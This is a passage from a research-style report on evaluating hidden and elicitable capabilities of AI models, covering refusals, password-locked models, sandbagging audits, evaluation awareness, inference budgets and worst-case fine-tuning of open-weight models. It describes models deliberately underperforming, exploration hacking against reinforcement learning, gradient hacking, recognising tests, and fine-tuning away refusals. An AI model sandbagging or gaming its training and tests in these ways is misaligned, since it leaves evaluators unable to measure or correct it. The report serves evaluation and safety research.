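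Removing knowledge also doesn't make a model unwilling to help. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Some were trained only on safe text. For others, the data included rewritten harmful text, with explanations of the danger and examples of refusals, from the start or after 20% or 60% of the training. Straight after pretraining and with ordinary sampling, the models trained only on safe text were the most likely to comply with harmful requests. Earlier researchers had suggested that a model never trained on text about harm may not recognise it, which could explain this result. Compliance is less dangerous when the model lacks accurate knowledge, but it becomes a problem once the user supplies the missing facts.

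### Removing a skill that depends on ordinary programming

Filtering has had less effect on hacking, at least in the one large public example. In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, and said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data to avoid extending what freely available models can do. The released version solved 81% of the tasks in the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the removal and 33.3% for Kimi K3 (Constantin 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

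According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the test's tasks used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing.

The removal doubled the share of unsolved tasks from 9.5% to 19%, but this cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the released model still matched a leading closed model from June on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Neither model completed the hardest range.

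The effect was probably modest in part because the removal came late. Moonshot cut security material from a middle stage of training and security tasks from reinforcement learning, while O'Brien and colleagues filtered all the training data from the start. Kimi K3.1 Pro was built on Kimi K3, so it probably inherited Kimi K3's security knowledge.

The other likely reason is that writing an exploit mostly takes skills that developers want. A model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it handles memory, and try again when something fails. It gets plenty of practice at this from harmless programming tasks, which Moonshot kept. Maier notes that Moonshot didn't aim to train the model to hack, and that the model's hacking ability rose steadily as general training increased. Deleting everything useful for hacking would leave a developer with a poor programming assistant, whereas deleting papers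 about a virus would remove little else of use.

The 90.5% figure is useful for judging the release because it gives some idea of what other people could get from the weights by adding security training back. It is not an upper limit, since they could add more security training than Moonshot removed. The 81% figure is a better estimate of what people can get from the model without modifying it.

### When a safe partial answer replaces a refusal

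Evaluators who separate refusals from failures usually assume that they can recognise a refusal. Recognising one has become harder since OpenAI changed how it trains models to handle risky requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the new method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5.

The older method of safety training taught models to decide whether to answer based on the request. OpenAI's o3, for example, fully answered a technical question about setting off a pyrotechnic material but refused when the same question was worded more suspiciously. The newer method focuses on the reply, teaching the model to choose between a direct answer, a "safe completion" that stays general and leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives.

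During reinforcement learning, each reply gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

r = h × s.

Suppose, with invented scores, that a complete set of dangerous instructions gets a helpfulness score of h = 1 and a safety score of s = 0, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal with h = 0.2 and s = 1 gets a reward of 0.2, and a general explanation with h = 0.7 and s = 1 gets 0.7. The model learns to give the general explanation. A reply can score well without completing the task because helpfulness here also includes offering useful alternatives.

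Yuan and colleagues found that this made replies safer when a request could have a good or a bad purpose, and made the model more helpful overall. This helps users, but it can mislead an evaluator who sorts replies into refusals and attempts.

In another example with invented numbers, two models with the same knowledge are each asked 100 dangerous questions. Both answer 30 correctly and get 10 wrong. The older model refuses the other 60, while the newer one refuses only 20 and gives general explanations for the remaining 40. If an evaluator discards refusals and counts the general explanations as failed attempts, the older model scores 30 out of 40, or 75%, and the newer one scores 30 out of 80, or about 38%. The newer model looks about half as capable, even though it has the same knowledge.

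METR's guidelines assumed that an attentive person with no technical knowledge could recognize a refusal. Such a person would not easily notice a missing temperature or concentration in an otherwise sensible answer, and even an expert may not be able to tell whether the model left it out on purpose. Graders therefore need at least one more category for such answers. Sam and colleagues used four when they checked whether their models were refusing harmless requests: helpful compliance, unhelpful compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. For dangerous questions, the more reliable check is to ask a helpful-only version of the model the same questions. If it supplies the missing detail, the deployed model was probably being cautious.

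### Whether refusal and ignorance look different inside a model

Evaluators would depend less on the wording of a refusal if they could see the reason for it in the model's internal activity. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for internal differences between refusals due to missing knowledge and refusals due to safety. They studied Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 213 sets of four similar prompts that they wrote. Each set had one prompt that was unanswerable because it concerned something that doesn't exist, one that was unsafe to answer, and a matching version of each that the model could answer normally. For example, an unanswerable prompt might ask for an invented person's phone number, and an unsafe one might ask for a real private individual's.

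For each kind of refusal, Son and colleagues subtracted the internal activity on the answerable prompts from the activity on the refused ones. The result is a direction representing the shift from answering to refusing. The directions for ignorance and safety were much alike, with a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. They differed clearly only in the last few layers, where the activity for ignorance was closer to words about availability and uncertainty, and the activity for safety was closer to words about law and privacy. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

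A simple classifier trained to detect safety refusals was also 80% to 86% accurate at detecting refusals from ignorance. A classifier trained on refusals from ignorance was only 58% to 63% accurate at detecting safety refusals, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. An evaluator who uses a general refusal detector could therefore mistake ignorance for a safety refusal and wrongly conclude that the model has the knowledge.

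The overlap also affects evaluators who weaken refusals by altering a model's internal activity. Son and colleagues expect that such changes may influence both kinds of refusal. If so, the altered model will also attempt questions it can't answer and make up some of its new answers. A drop in refusals would then not be enough to show that the model was hiding anything, so evaluators have to check whether the new answers are right.

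The study doesn't show how to detect when a model is lying about what it knows. Its prompts were single questions with clear reasons for refusing, and the questions used to test ignorance had no answer to know. A model that knows the answer but claims not to is a different case, and the activity in its last layers might reflect the excuse it is about to give.

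## Does further training expose a capability that a model is holding back?

An evaluator who suspects that a model is hiding an ability can try to use further training to stop it. If a little training always worked, evaluators could already measure what a model can do when it tries by training it on the dangerous task and then testing it. But if training sometimes fails without any sign of failure, evaluators can't tell whether a low score comes from a weak model or a strong one that is holding back.

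In experiments so far, training has usually exposed the hidden ability when evaluators had examples of the task done correctly, and a single example was often enough. Without such examples, the results are mixed. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that researchers trained or instructed to hide an ability, so it may not apply to a model that hides one without being trained or instructed to.

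### What each kind of test assumes

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger sorted evaluations by what evaluators have to believe before they can trust the results. For example, evaluators could test whether a model can rent cloud computers and train another model on them by asking it to do so. A low score would be informative only if the model wasn't gaming the test, and the test itself couldn't establish that. Hubinger expected advanced models to recognise tests more easily than evaluators could disguise them, because checking an example is often easier than making one. A commenter doubted this, since for many problems the two are equally hard.

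The evaluators could instead use reinforcement learning, which should train away deliberate failure. They then have to assume that the model isn't exploration hacking, which means deliberately avoiding successful attempts during training, because reinforcement learning has nothing to strengthen if the model never succeeds.

In supervised fine-tuning, evaluators train the model to reproduce correct examples prepared in advance. The model makes no attempts during this training, so it can't withhold any. The remaining worry is gradient hacking, in which a model interferes with how training changes it. Hubinger thought this was so difficult that evaluators could probably trust supervised fine-tuning until models were well beyond human ability, except in unusual designs such as a model that can edit its own weights.

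Supervised fine-tuning needs examples from someone who can do the task, but reinforcement learning can work if people can only recognise success. For tasks where people can produce only weak examples, Hubinger suggested fine-tuning the model on those and then using reinforcement learning to improve on them.

One reader pointed out that reinforcement learning is sometimes the better test even when good examples exist. A model trained on recordings of expert players might never score 3 million points at the arcade game Q*bert, but reinforcement learning might discover a bug that makes the score easy to reach. Hubinger agreed, and said that training on examples measures whether a model can do a task as people do it, while reinforcement learning measures whether it can find any way to do it. The second ability matters for cyberattacks.

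### Three claims behind a low score after fine-tuning

In its post on elicitation, Redwood Research worries about more mundane failures than gradient hacking. Clymer considers an evaluator who fine-tunes a model on one set of tasks and tests it on another. For a low test score to show that the model lacks the ability, three things have to be true:

1. If the model holds back on the test tasks, it also holds back on the training tasks.
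2. Holding back on the training tasks earns it a worse training score.
3. Training responds by removing the behaviour, on the test tasks as well.

As Clymer's collusion example showed, splitting the tasks at random supports the claim about the training tasks only if there are many tasks. If a model holds back on a tenth of the tasks in a large pool, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that five randomly chosen training tasks will include none of those. With 50 training tasks, the chance falls to about 0.5%.

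Evaluators also have a reason to make the two sets differ, since training on the dangerous task itself may teach it. Clymer thinks one could probably train even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, to behave harmfully whenever the year 2024 appears in its prompt, which would be little evidence of what GPT-2 could do before that training. But the more the sets differ, the easier it is for a model to hold back on only one of them. A model may also distinguish its own writing from other people's, in which case what it learns from human demonstrations may not affect its own answers. Clymer suggests mixing human and model-written passages within each demonstration, and watching for a growing gap between how well the model predicts good answers and how well it produces them.

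The claim about a worse training score fails if nobody can recognise or demonstrate the model's best work. Human graders can spend a week checking something that an AI agent produced in five minutes, so Clymer expects this to become a general problem only when models are highly superhuman. It could arise much earlier for particular skills, such as identifying an anonymous author from their prose, or on tasks like those in RE-Bench, where models work differently from human experts.

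Clymer argues that training should remove the behaviour mainly because holding back depends on a simple rule, roughly "do badly here", which should take few examples to remove, as with refusals. But training can put very little pressure on the model to stop. If a model holds back on two of 1,000 training tasks, correcting this raises its average success rate by at most 0.2 percentage points. Even if one of those two tasks is the one that matters, an imprecise training process could easily fail to correct this.

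Exploration hacking can also prevent reinforcement learning from removing sandbagging. Clymer thinks people can often deal with blatant cases by naming an approach the model has avoided and asking it to try that approach. Developers could automate some of this by having one model propose approaches a thoughtful person might suggest and another check whether the model under test carried them out competently. If its performance was suspiciously poor, a person would write a solution for the model under test to learn from.

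### Models that hide an ability until they see a password

To find out how often training works, researchers need models whose hidden ability they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models by fine-tuning them on examples that showed a strong answer if the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answer if it didn't. The resulting models performed well with the password and badly without it. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password and compared the result with the score that the password gave.

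Most of the locked models had about 7 billion parameters, and most of the weak models they imitated had 1 billion. The tasks were programming, mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions.

On the three tasks with long written answers, one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU, which has one-letter answers, took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because such short answers give the model less information and are easier to memorise.

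Good demonstrations restored almost the full ability on every task except explaining mistakes. The locked model had learned to explain mistakes through a form of reinforcement learning, which made its best explanations better than the reference explanations the researchers used as demonstrations. This is a small example of the problem Clymer describes, in which a model's best work exceeds what its trainers can show it.

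Weaker demonstrations gave worse results. Locked models trained on examples from Llama 7B, an early open-weight model, outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed well below their full ability, however many examples they saw. In its 2024 tests of Claude 3, Anthropic had similarly fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues think their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from those tests. Other researchers later found a partial remedy. Training a locked model for a very large number of passes over as few as two poor answers often made it perform much better than those answers.

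Training on demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also restored the model's abilities in the others, and sometimes restored abilities that the researchers had hidden behind a different password. But training on demonstrations from a subject in which the model had never hidden its abilities had little effect. An evaluator therefore can't rely on harmless tasks to train away sandbagging on dangerous ones.

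Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to recover the abilities without demonstrations. In one form of reinforcement learning, the locked model wrote 640 answers, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. The model regained most of its ability at programming and at explaining mistakes, but only if the weak model it imitated was sometimes right. When it imitated the 1-billion-parameter model, which was very bad at mathematics, it rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce and recovered much less of its mathematical ability. A model that imitated random output never recovered.

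Fine-tuning may have hidden these abilities only superficially, in which case more fine-tuning could easily recover them. To test this, the researchers trained tiny models on a toy task, locking some from the start of training and others by fine-tuning. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as the others, though the number was still small.

### Cheaper ways to recover a hidden ability

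Outside testers often lack the access needed to fine-tune a model, so researchers have also looked for methods that don't change its weights. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 study by Felix Hofstätter and colleagues, compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it answers. The study used both ordinary password-locked models and a tougher kind made with circuit breaking.

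On multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction, prompting methods such as including solved examples in the prompt recovered the hidden ability of both kinds of model, but steering did not. On programming problems, the more resistant models yielded only to training, either on the task itself or on complying with requests they would normally refuse. Unlocking multiple-choice answers is thus weak evidence that the same prompts would unlock a long task, such as writing an exploit. Combining methods often helped, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever testers can do it.

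More selective changes inside the model may do better than steering did. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that pass information between words. They told four models with 20 to 70 billion parameters to answer MMLU questions either correctly or incorrectly, and measured which heads were active together. When a model answered incorrectly on purpose, heads that normally worked as a group were less closely connected.

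The researchers then switched off the heads whose connections had weakened most. This recovered more of the suppressed accuracy than switching off the same number of random heads, and it lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points when the model was answering honestly. But Niyigaba and colleagues chose the heads by comparing honest and dishonest answers from the same model. If a model hides its ability even when told to do its best, an evaluator has no honest answers to compare.

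### When reinforcement learning has nothing to reward

Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models sometimes got answers right by accident, which gave reinforcement learning something to work with. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained models to avoid success more deliberately. They then tried to recover the ability with a method in which the model attempts each problem several times and training compares the attempts. An attempt with reward R gets the weight

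A = (R − m) / s,

where m is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive weight more likely. If every attempt fails, the rewards are all the same and training has nothing to prefer. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts and makes eight at each problem will have at least one success in about 57% of groups (1 − 0.9⁸). If it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, only about one group in 12,500 will contain a success.

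Jang and colleagues used Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. In their more realistic experiments, the locked model underperformed only when the prompt contained a sign of a safety evaluation. On a programming benchmark, the original model passed about 65% of the test cases. The locked model also passed about 65% when the sign was absent, but only about 20% when it was present. Reinforcement learning barely changed the 20% score of the most thoroughly locked version, but it doubled or tripled the score of a weakly locked version.

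The result was more striking on biology questions that the model could research with a search tool. During reinforcement learning, its accuracy improved in ordinary contexts and fell in contexts that looked like a test, even though the training rewarded accuracy in both. Evaluators who saw only the results from the test-like contexts might have concluded that the model couldn't learn the task.

Supervised fine-tuning quickly recovered both abilities. On the biology questions, ten training steps raised accuracy in the test context from 80% to 98%, matching a control model. Programming took about 80 to 100 steps. The programming demonstrations came from a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model, and the researchers kept only its good solutions. Evaluators may therefore not need a demonstrator as capable as the model under test if they can pick out the demonstrator's best work.

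Jang and colleagues found it harder to build models that resisted training on tasks with partial credit than on questions marked only right or wrong, because partial credit gives different attempts different rewards. Evaluators who use reinforcement learning therefore have a reason to reward each stage of a cyberattack separately, even if they report only complete attacks.

These experiments covered one family of fairly small models and one reinforcement learning algorithm. Building a model that reliably resisted further training took many tries. Telling a model to underperform was much less effective than training it to. On a benchmark about writing fast code for AI chips, a model that was only told to underperform recovered within 100 training steps, while the trained one kept underperforming for more than 500.

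Jang and colleagues also checked whether leading models would behave this way without special training. When the models learned only that they were in reinforcement learning, most answered honestly or held back dangerous information for safety reasons. They gave little sign of trying to influence the training. When the prompt also gave them a motive and a plan, accuracy fell by as much as 58 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

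In a further test, 12 models had access to files containing information about their training. An automated judge classed 18% of the runs as exploration hacking when the files contained the least information, and 23% when they contained the most. Many models reasoned about the training but didn't act on their reasoning. Jang and colleagues conclude that the models had the reasoning ability but mostly lacked the inclination. Developers have since released more capable models, and the inclination could change from one version to the next.

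### Removing sandbagging without detecting it

An evaluator may want to know whether a model was holding back, as well as what it can do, because deliberate underperformance would be a warning about the model's aims even if training had already removed it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people can detect such underperformance. One team at AISI and two other organisations prepared five models. Two underperformed unless they received a password, and the other three were harmless but had features meant to mislead investigators. A second team had to identify the two that underperformed.

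Without training the models, the investigators classified only one of the five correctly, despite spending up to 160 person-hours. They thought all three harmless models were probably sandbagging. One of these was a copy of the small, trusted model they were using for comparison, padded with extra layers that did nothing. The padding made it look like a much larger model, so they expected it to perform better. They also judged one of the sandbagging models safe to deploy.

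Reading transcripts had worked fairly well in a practice game, but it failed against models that closely imitated a weaker model's mistakes. Prompting was no better, because harmless models often improved with prompting as much as sandbaggers did. Probes, simple classifiers meant to detect signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity, correctly flagged one sandbagger. But they also reacted to harmless quirks in other models, and the investigators didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

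In a second round, the investigators could train the models, but they correctly judged whether a model was sandbagging in only two of five cases, when tossing a coin for each would average 2.5. Training did fully restore the ability of the model that underperformed across many tasks. The investigators fine-tuned it repeatedly on one correct solution to a task, and the result raised their estimate that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%.

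The other sandbagger underperformed only on hacking challenges. The investigators ran out of time to train it on those, and training it on other tasks revealed nothing. Taylor and colleagues later found that one demonstration of a hacking challenge would have raised its score by about 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13 points, so more than half of the 35-point increase may have been new skill. The 35-point figure would be a reasonable estimate of what someone who stole the weights could gain with one example, but it would overestimate what the model could have done by itself.

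Harmless models also improved after training. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and most reached nearly 100% at noughts and crosses, because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves. A large gain therefore doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on demonstrations of the tasks being tested, whether or not they suspect sandbagging, because this removes both deliberate and accidental underperformance.

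They found no easy substitute for this. Training models to stop refusing harmful requests had worked in *The Elicitation Game* but recovered nothing here. Taylor and colleagues point out that earlier studies often used training material much closer to the test tasks.

Adding random noise to a model's weights was also less useful than earlier work had suggested. Noise usually makes a model perform worse, but it can improve performance by disrupting whatever is suppressing an ability. Researchers had reported that this improvement reliably identified sandbaggers. Jang and colleagues saw a temporary improvement like this in their locked models. In the auditing game, the best score with noise averaged 9% above the original on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 4% above it where it wasn't, a difference too small to identify a sandbagger with confidence.

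Asking the model whether it is sandbagging is no more reliable. According to *Did you lie?* (2026), an ordinary version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters falsely admitted to sandbagging in response to 3 of 11 questions about it, and a smaller Llama did so in response to 6.

### What an artificially locked model can stand in for

Locked models are most informative when a method fails on them. If reinforcement learning can't recover an ability from a model that follows a fixed rule, evaluators have no good reason to trust it to do so with a model that might adapt. Success is weaker evidence, because researchers deliberately built the locked model to underperform, and its hidden ability may be unusually easy to reach. Greenblatt and colleagues note that they had trained their models to do well at the hidden task.

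A model that hid an ability for its own reasons might also be easier to catch. The sandbaggers in the auditing game had learned when and how to underperform, so they didn't have to reason about it. Taylor and colleagues expect that a real sandbagger might need to reason about which tasks to fail and how, and that people could discover the plan by reading its written reasoning. This would only help while models reasoned in writing that people could follow. But a model with its own aims might perform well during training to avoid being changed and then underperform again afterwards, which a fixed password rule doesn't reproduce.

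Clymer thinks evaluators can deal with much of this uncertainty by testing several very different kinds of locked model. If the tendency to hold back is a simple rule, training should remove it whatever caused it, so success with varied models would support that explanation. But these experiments only test whether training can restore an ability that someone has already seen, so they can't show whether a model has another ability that no password or prompt has ever brought out.

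Supervised fine-tuning may also become harder to use. *An empirical study of methods for sfting opaque reasoning* raises the possibility that future models will reason in strange English or in internal numbers instead of words. People could then still write correct final answers, but not the reasoning that leads to them. Training a model on demonstrations without the right reasoning might teach it little or make its performance worse.

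### Models that recognise a test

A model that holds back only in tests must be able to recognize a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each was a test. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three families of closed models.

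The wording of the questions mattered considerably. A set that worked well for one model could work poorly for another, so Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each. They treat the results as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked. This assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested.

Some of this information is also present inside models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could tell test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of the six models studied, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale. A classifier can find such a difference even if the model does not use it.

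A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. It also cites a study by Nayan and colleagues, which found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities, and that a model can be good at one and poor at another. A high score on EvalDetectBench is therefore a reason to look for sandbagging, but it isn't evidence that the model is sandbagging.

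A model's ability to recognise tests is a more serious problem when evaluators want to know how it is inclined to behave. One outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the tests. Training the model to behave well in the tests would have destroyed what the evaluator was trying to measure.

Capability tests don't have this difficulty, because evaluators can train the model to succeed and then test it. In Jang and colleagues' biology experiment, an explicit label marked when the model was in a test. Ten steps of training on demonstrations, half of which carried the same label, were enough to restore its performance. For a task that nobody can demonstrate, evaluators would have to use reinforcement learning, which had failed on the same model.

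## How much can later tools and outside training add to the same weights?

People who have a copy of a model's weights can recover hidden abilities, and they can also make the model more capable by running it with better software, letting it work for longer and training it on new material. The more this adds over the years, the larger the safety margin a developer needs before publishing a model. In cybersecurity, letting recent models work for longer has added roughly as much as a year of new releases, but in some other fields it has added almost nothing. There is much less evidence about what outsiders could achieve over several years.

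### A common scale for different improvements

Ten percentage points on a maths test may represent a much bigger improvement than ten points on a hacking test. To compare them, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted both into training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement from a technique applied after training. If a model trained with compute C does as well with the technique as a model trained with compute C′ does without it, the gain is

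G = C′ / C.

This assumes that both training runs were efficient, so that C and C′ are the least compute that would reach each score.

Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks, each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 percentage points, and a new scaffold raises the model's score to 27%. Gaining those 7 points through training alone would take about 5 times as much compute (10^0.7), so the scaffold's gain, measured in compute, is about 5. On another set of tasks, where a tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points, the same 7-point improvement is a gain of only about 2.2 (10^0.35). A large gain can therefore mean that a technique is powerful, or just that more training compute does little for the task.

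Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running new experiments. They covered five kinds of technique: tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The gain was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

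Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Some techniques didn't make the model more expensive to run, while others made it a hundred times more expensive. The training behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, had the most extreme result, with a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language tests. The gain was probably so large because pretraining alone does little to teach a model to follow instructions.

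Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate, and they didn't know how gains combine. Two techniques that each match a 5-fold increase in training compute may together match much less than a 25-fold increase. Researchers also tend to publish techniques that worked, on tests that suit those techniques, so the figures may be too high for a dangerous task the researchers didn't have in mind. The range has still been influential, and AISI cites research that puts the benefit of elicitation at 5 to 20 times more training compute.

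### GPT-4 after its release

METR's 2024 experiments on GPT-4 found smaller benefits from tools. The experiments used 195 tasks, including repairing servers, writing small programs and answering research questions. OpenAI's training had raised the model's score by 26 percentage points, and METR's own work added only 8 more. In METR's most elaborate scaffold, the model proposed eight actions at each step, and a second model, trained on nearly 9,000 human ratings, chose the best. Two scaffolds published by other people did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one.

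METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it well to act as an agent. It still expected substantial room for improvement, partly because its testers could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service. METR's results may also overstate how much OpenAI's training contributed, because METR spent only a day or two finding a good prompt for the base model.

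Barnes told Filan that the public had made fewer discoveries about GPT-4 than the evaluators had mostly expected, which supports the same conclusion. But the public had access to GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service. Someone with the weights could also have tried the kind of further training that OpenAI used to keep improving the model, so this is weak evidence about models that people can download or steal. Barnes also suspected that people were using only a small part of what the models could do.

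In a later online discussion, one participant argued from the modest gains METR found that a better scaffold helped less than waiting six months for developers to improve their training. The participant conceded that reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, had shown that training could add much more than it had before. That gain may be expensive. Another participant pointed out that xAI had spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning for its model Grok 4 as on pretraining it. Few people who download a model could afford anything similar, though a government might.

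### The same models with larger budgets

METR let GPT-4 use up to 500,000 tokens on each task, and its performance had stopped improving by then. Recent models keep improving with far more. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests by the institute and the security company Irregular, which reran older and newer models on hacking tasks with much larger budgets than usual. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the full budget cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which most criminals could afford.

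The older models gained less from the larger budgets. Cheaper computing in 2028 may therefore add less to a 2026 model than to 2028 models, because the older model is worse at keeping a long task on track. AISI also gave the models a scaffold that summarised their earlier work when it no longer fitted in memory, so it couldn't say exactly how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the scaffold.

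In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended the experiment to other subjects. They tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and let them submit an answer many times. On the main set of hacking challenges, all ten models' scores were still rising at 50 million tokens. The table gives the average improvement on the other subjects from raising the token budget beyond the most that evaluators typically allow.

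| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench, work at a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
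| HealthBench, medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in mathematics varied widely between models, and that test had only 12 problems. The software gains look small partly because evaluators already allow large budgets for those tests. But on the medical questions, a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference.

A likely reason is that extra work helps most when a model can check its own results. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and 8.3 when they weren't. A model attacking a computer can usually see whether the attack worked, while a model advising someone on growing a virus has to wait for that person to do the experiment. So larger budgets will probably increase the danger from hacking more than the danger from biological weapons, at least until models can run experiments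 themselves.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the improvement in hacking as a time horizon, but at an 80% success rate instead of METR's 50%. For the leading models, the horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months as new models came out. At that rate, a sevenfold increase would take about 13 months (4.7 × log₂ 7). With the larger budget, the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper, so the same increase would take about 8 months. Like the participant who favoured waiting for better training, another participant had put the gain in terms of time, guessing that vast amounts of extra computing might bring abilities forward by 6 to 12 months, at a much higher cost.

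A small token budget can also hide an ability completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into The Last Ones, one of its simulated networks. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that none of the models could complete it.

Evaluators can separate the effect of the budget from luck by calculating what a finished run would have scored if stopped earlier. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) did this with a limit of $0.80 per task. On Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, success rose with spending, but much more for some models than for others. DeepSeek v4 Pro appeared to gain almost nothing, but its original run had a low limit, so stopping it earlier cut off little work. On the BOTS v1 benchmark, the most expensive runs didn't necessarily do best.

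These experiments are good evidence that a test with a small budget can badly underestimate what a model can do. They are weaker evidence about future tools, because none of the models was much more than a year old. GPT-4 Turbo's jump on buffer overflows shows that a new scaffold can occasionally improve results much more than a larger budget can.

### OpenAI's attempt to find the worst case

Before OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous other people could make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

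They first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, while its scores on general tests stayed about the same. They then trained two versions to perform as well as possible, one in biology with access to a web browser and the other in hacking.

Wallace and colleagues mainly compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

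| Test of the further-trained gpt-oss | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
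| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About the same | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek with a browser |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Worse | Not tested |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not tested |

Refusals can hide much of a model's ability. On questions about biological threats that required long answers, the released model scored zero because it refused, while the version trained in biology scored higher than the human experts' 20%. On a test of finding errors in protocols, the model still scored below the experts' 54%, even after extra training aimed at that task.

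Training improved the model's hacking very little. The original model never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and web browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues also tried training it on a stronger model's solutions and having it choose among several actions at each step, but no method added more than four points.

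An attacker can also simply keep trying. To estimate how much this would help, Wallace and colleagues fitted the formula

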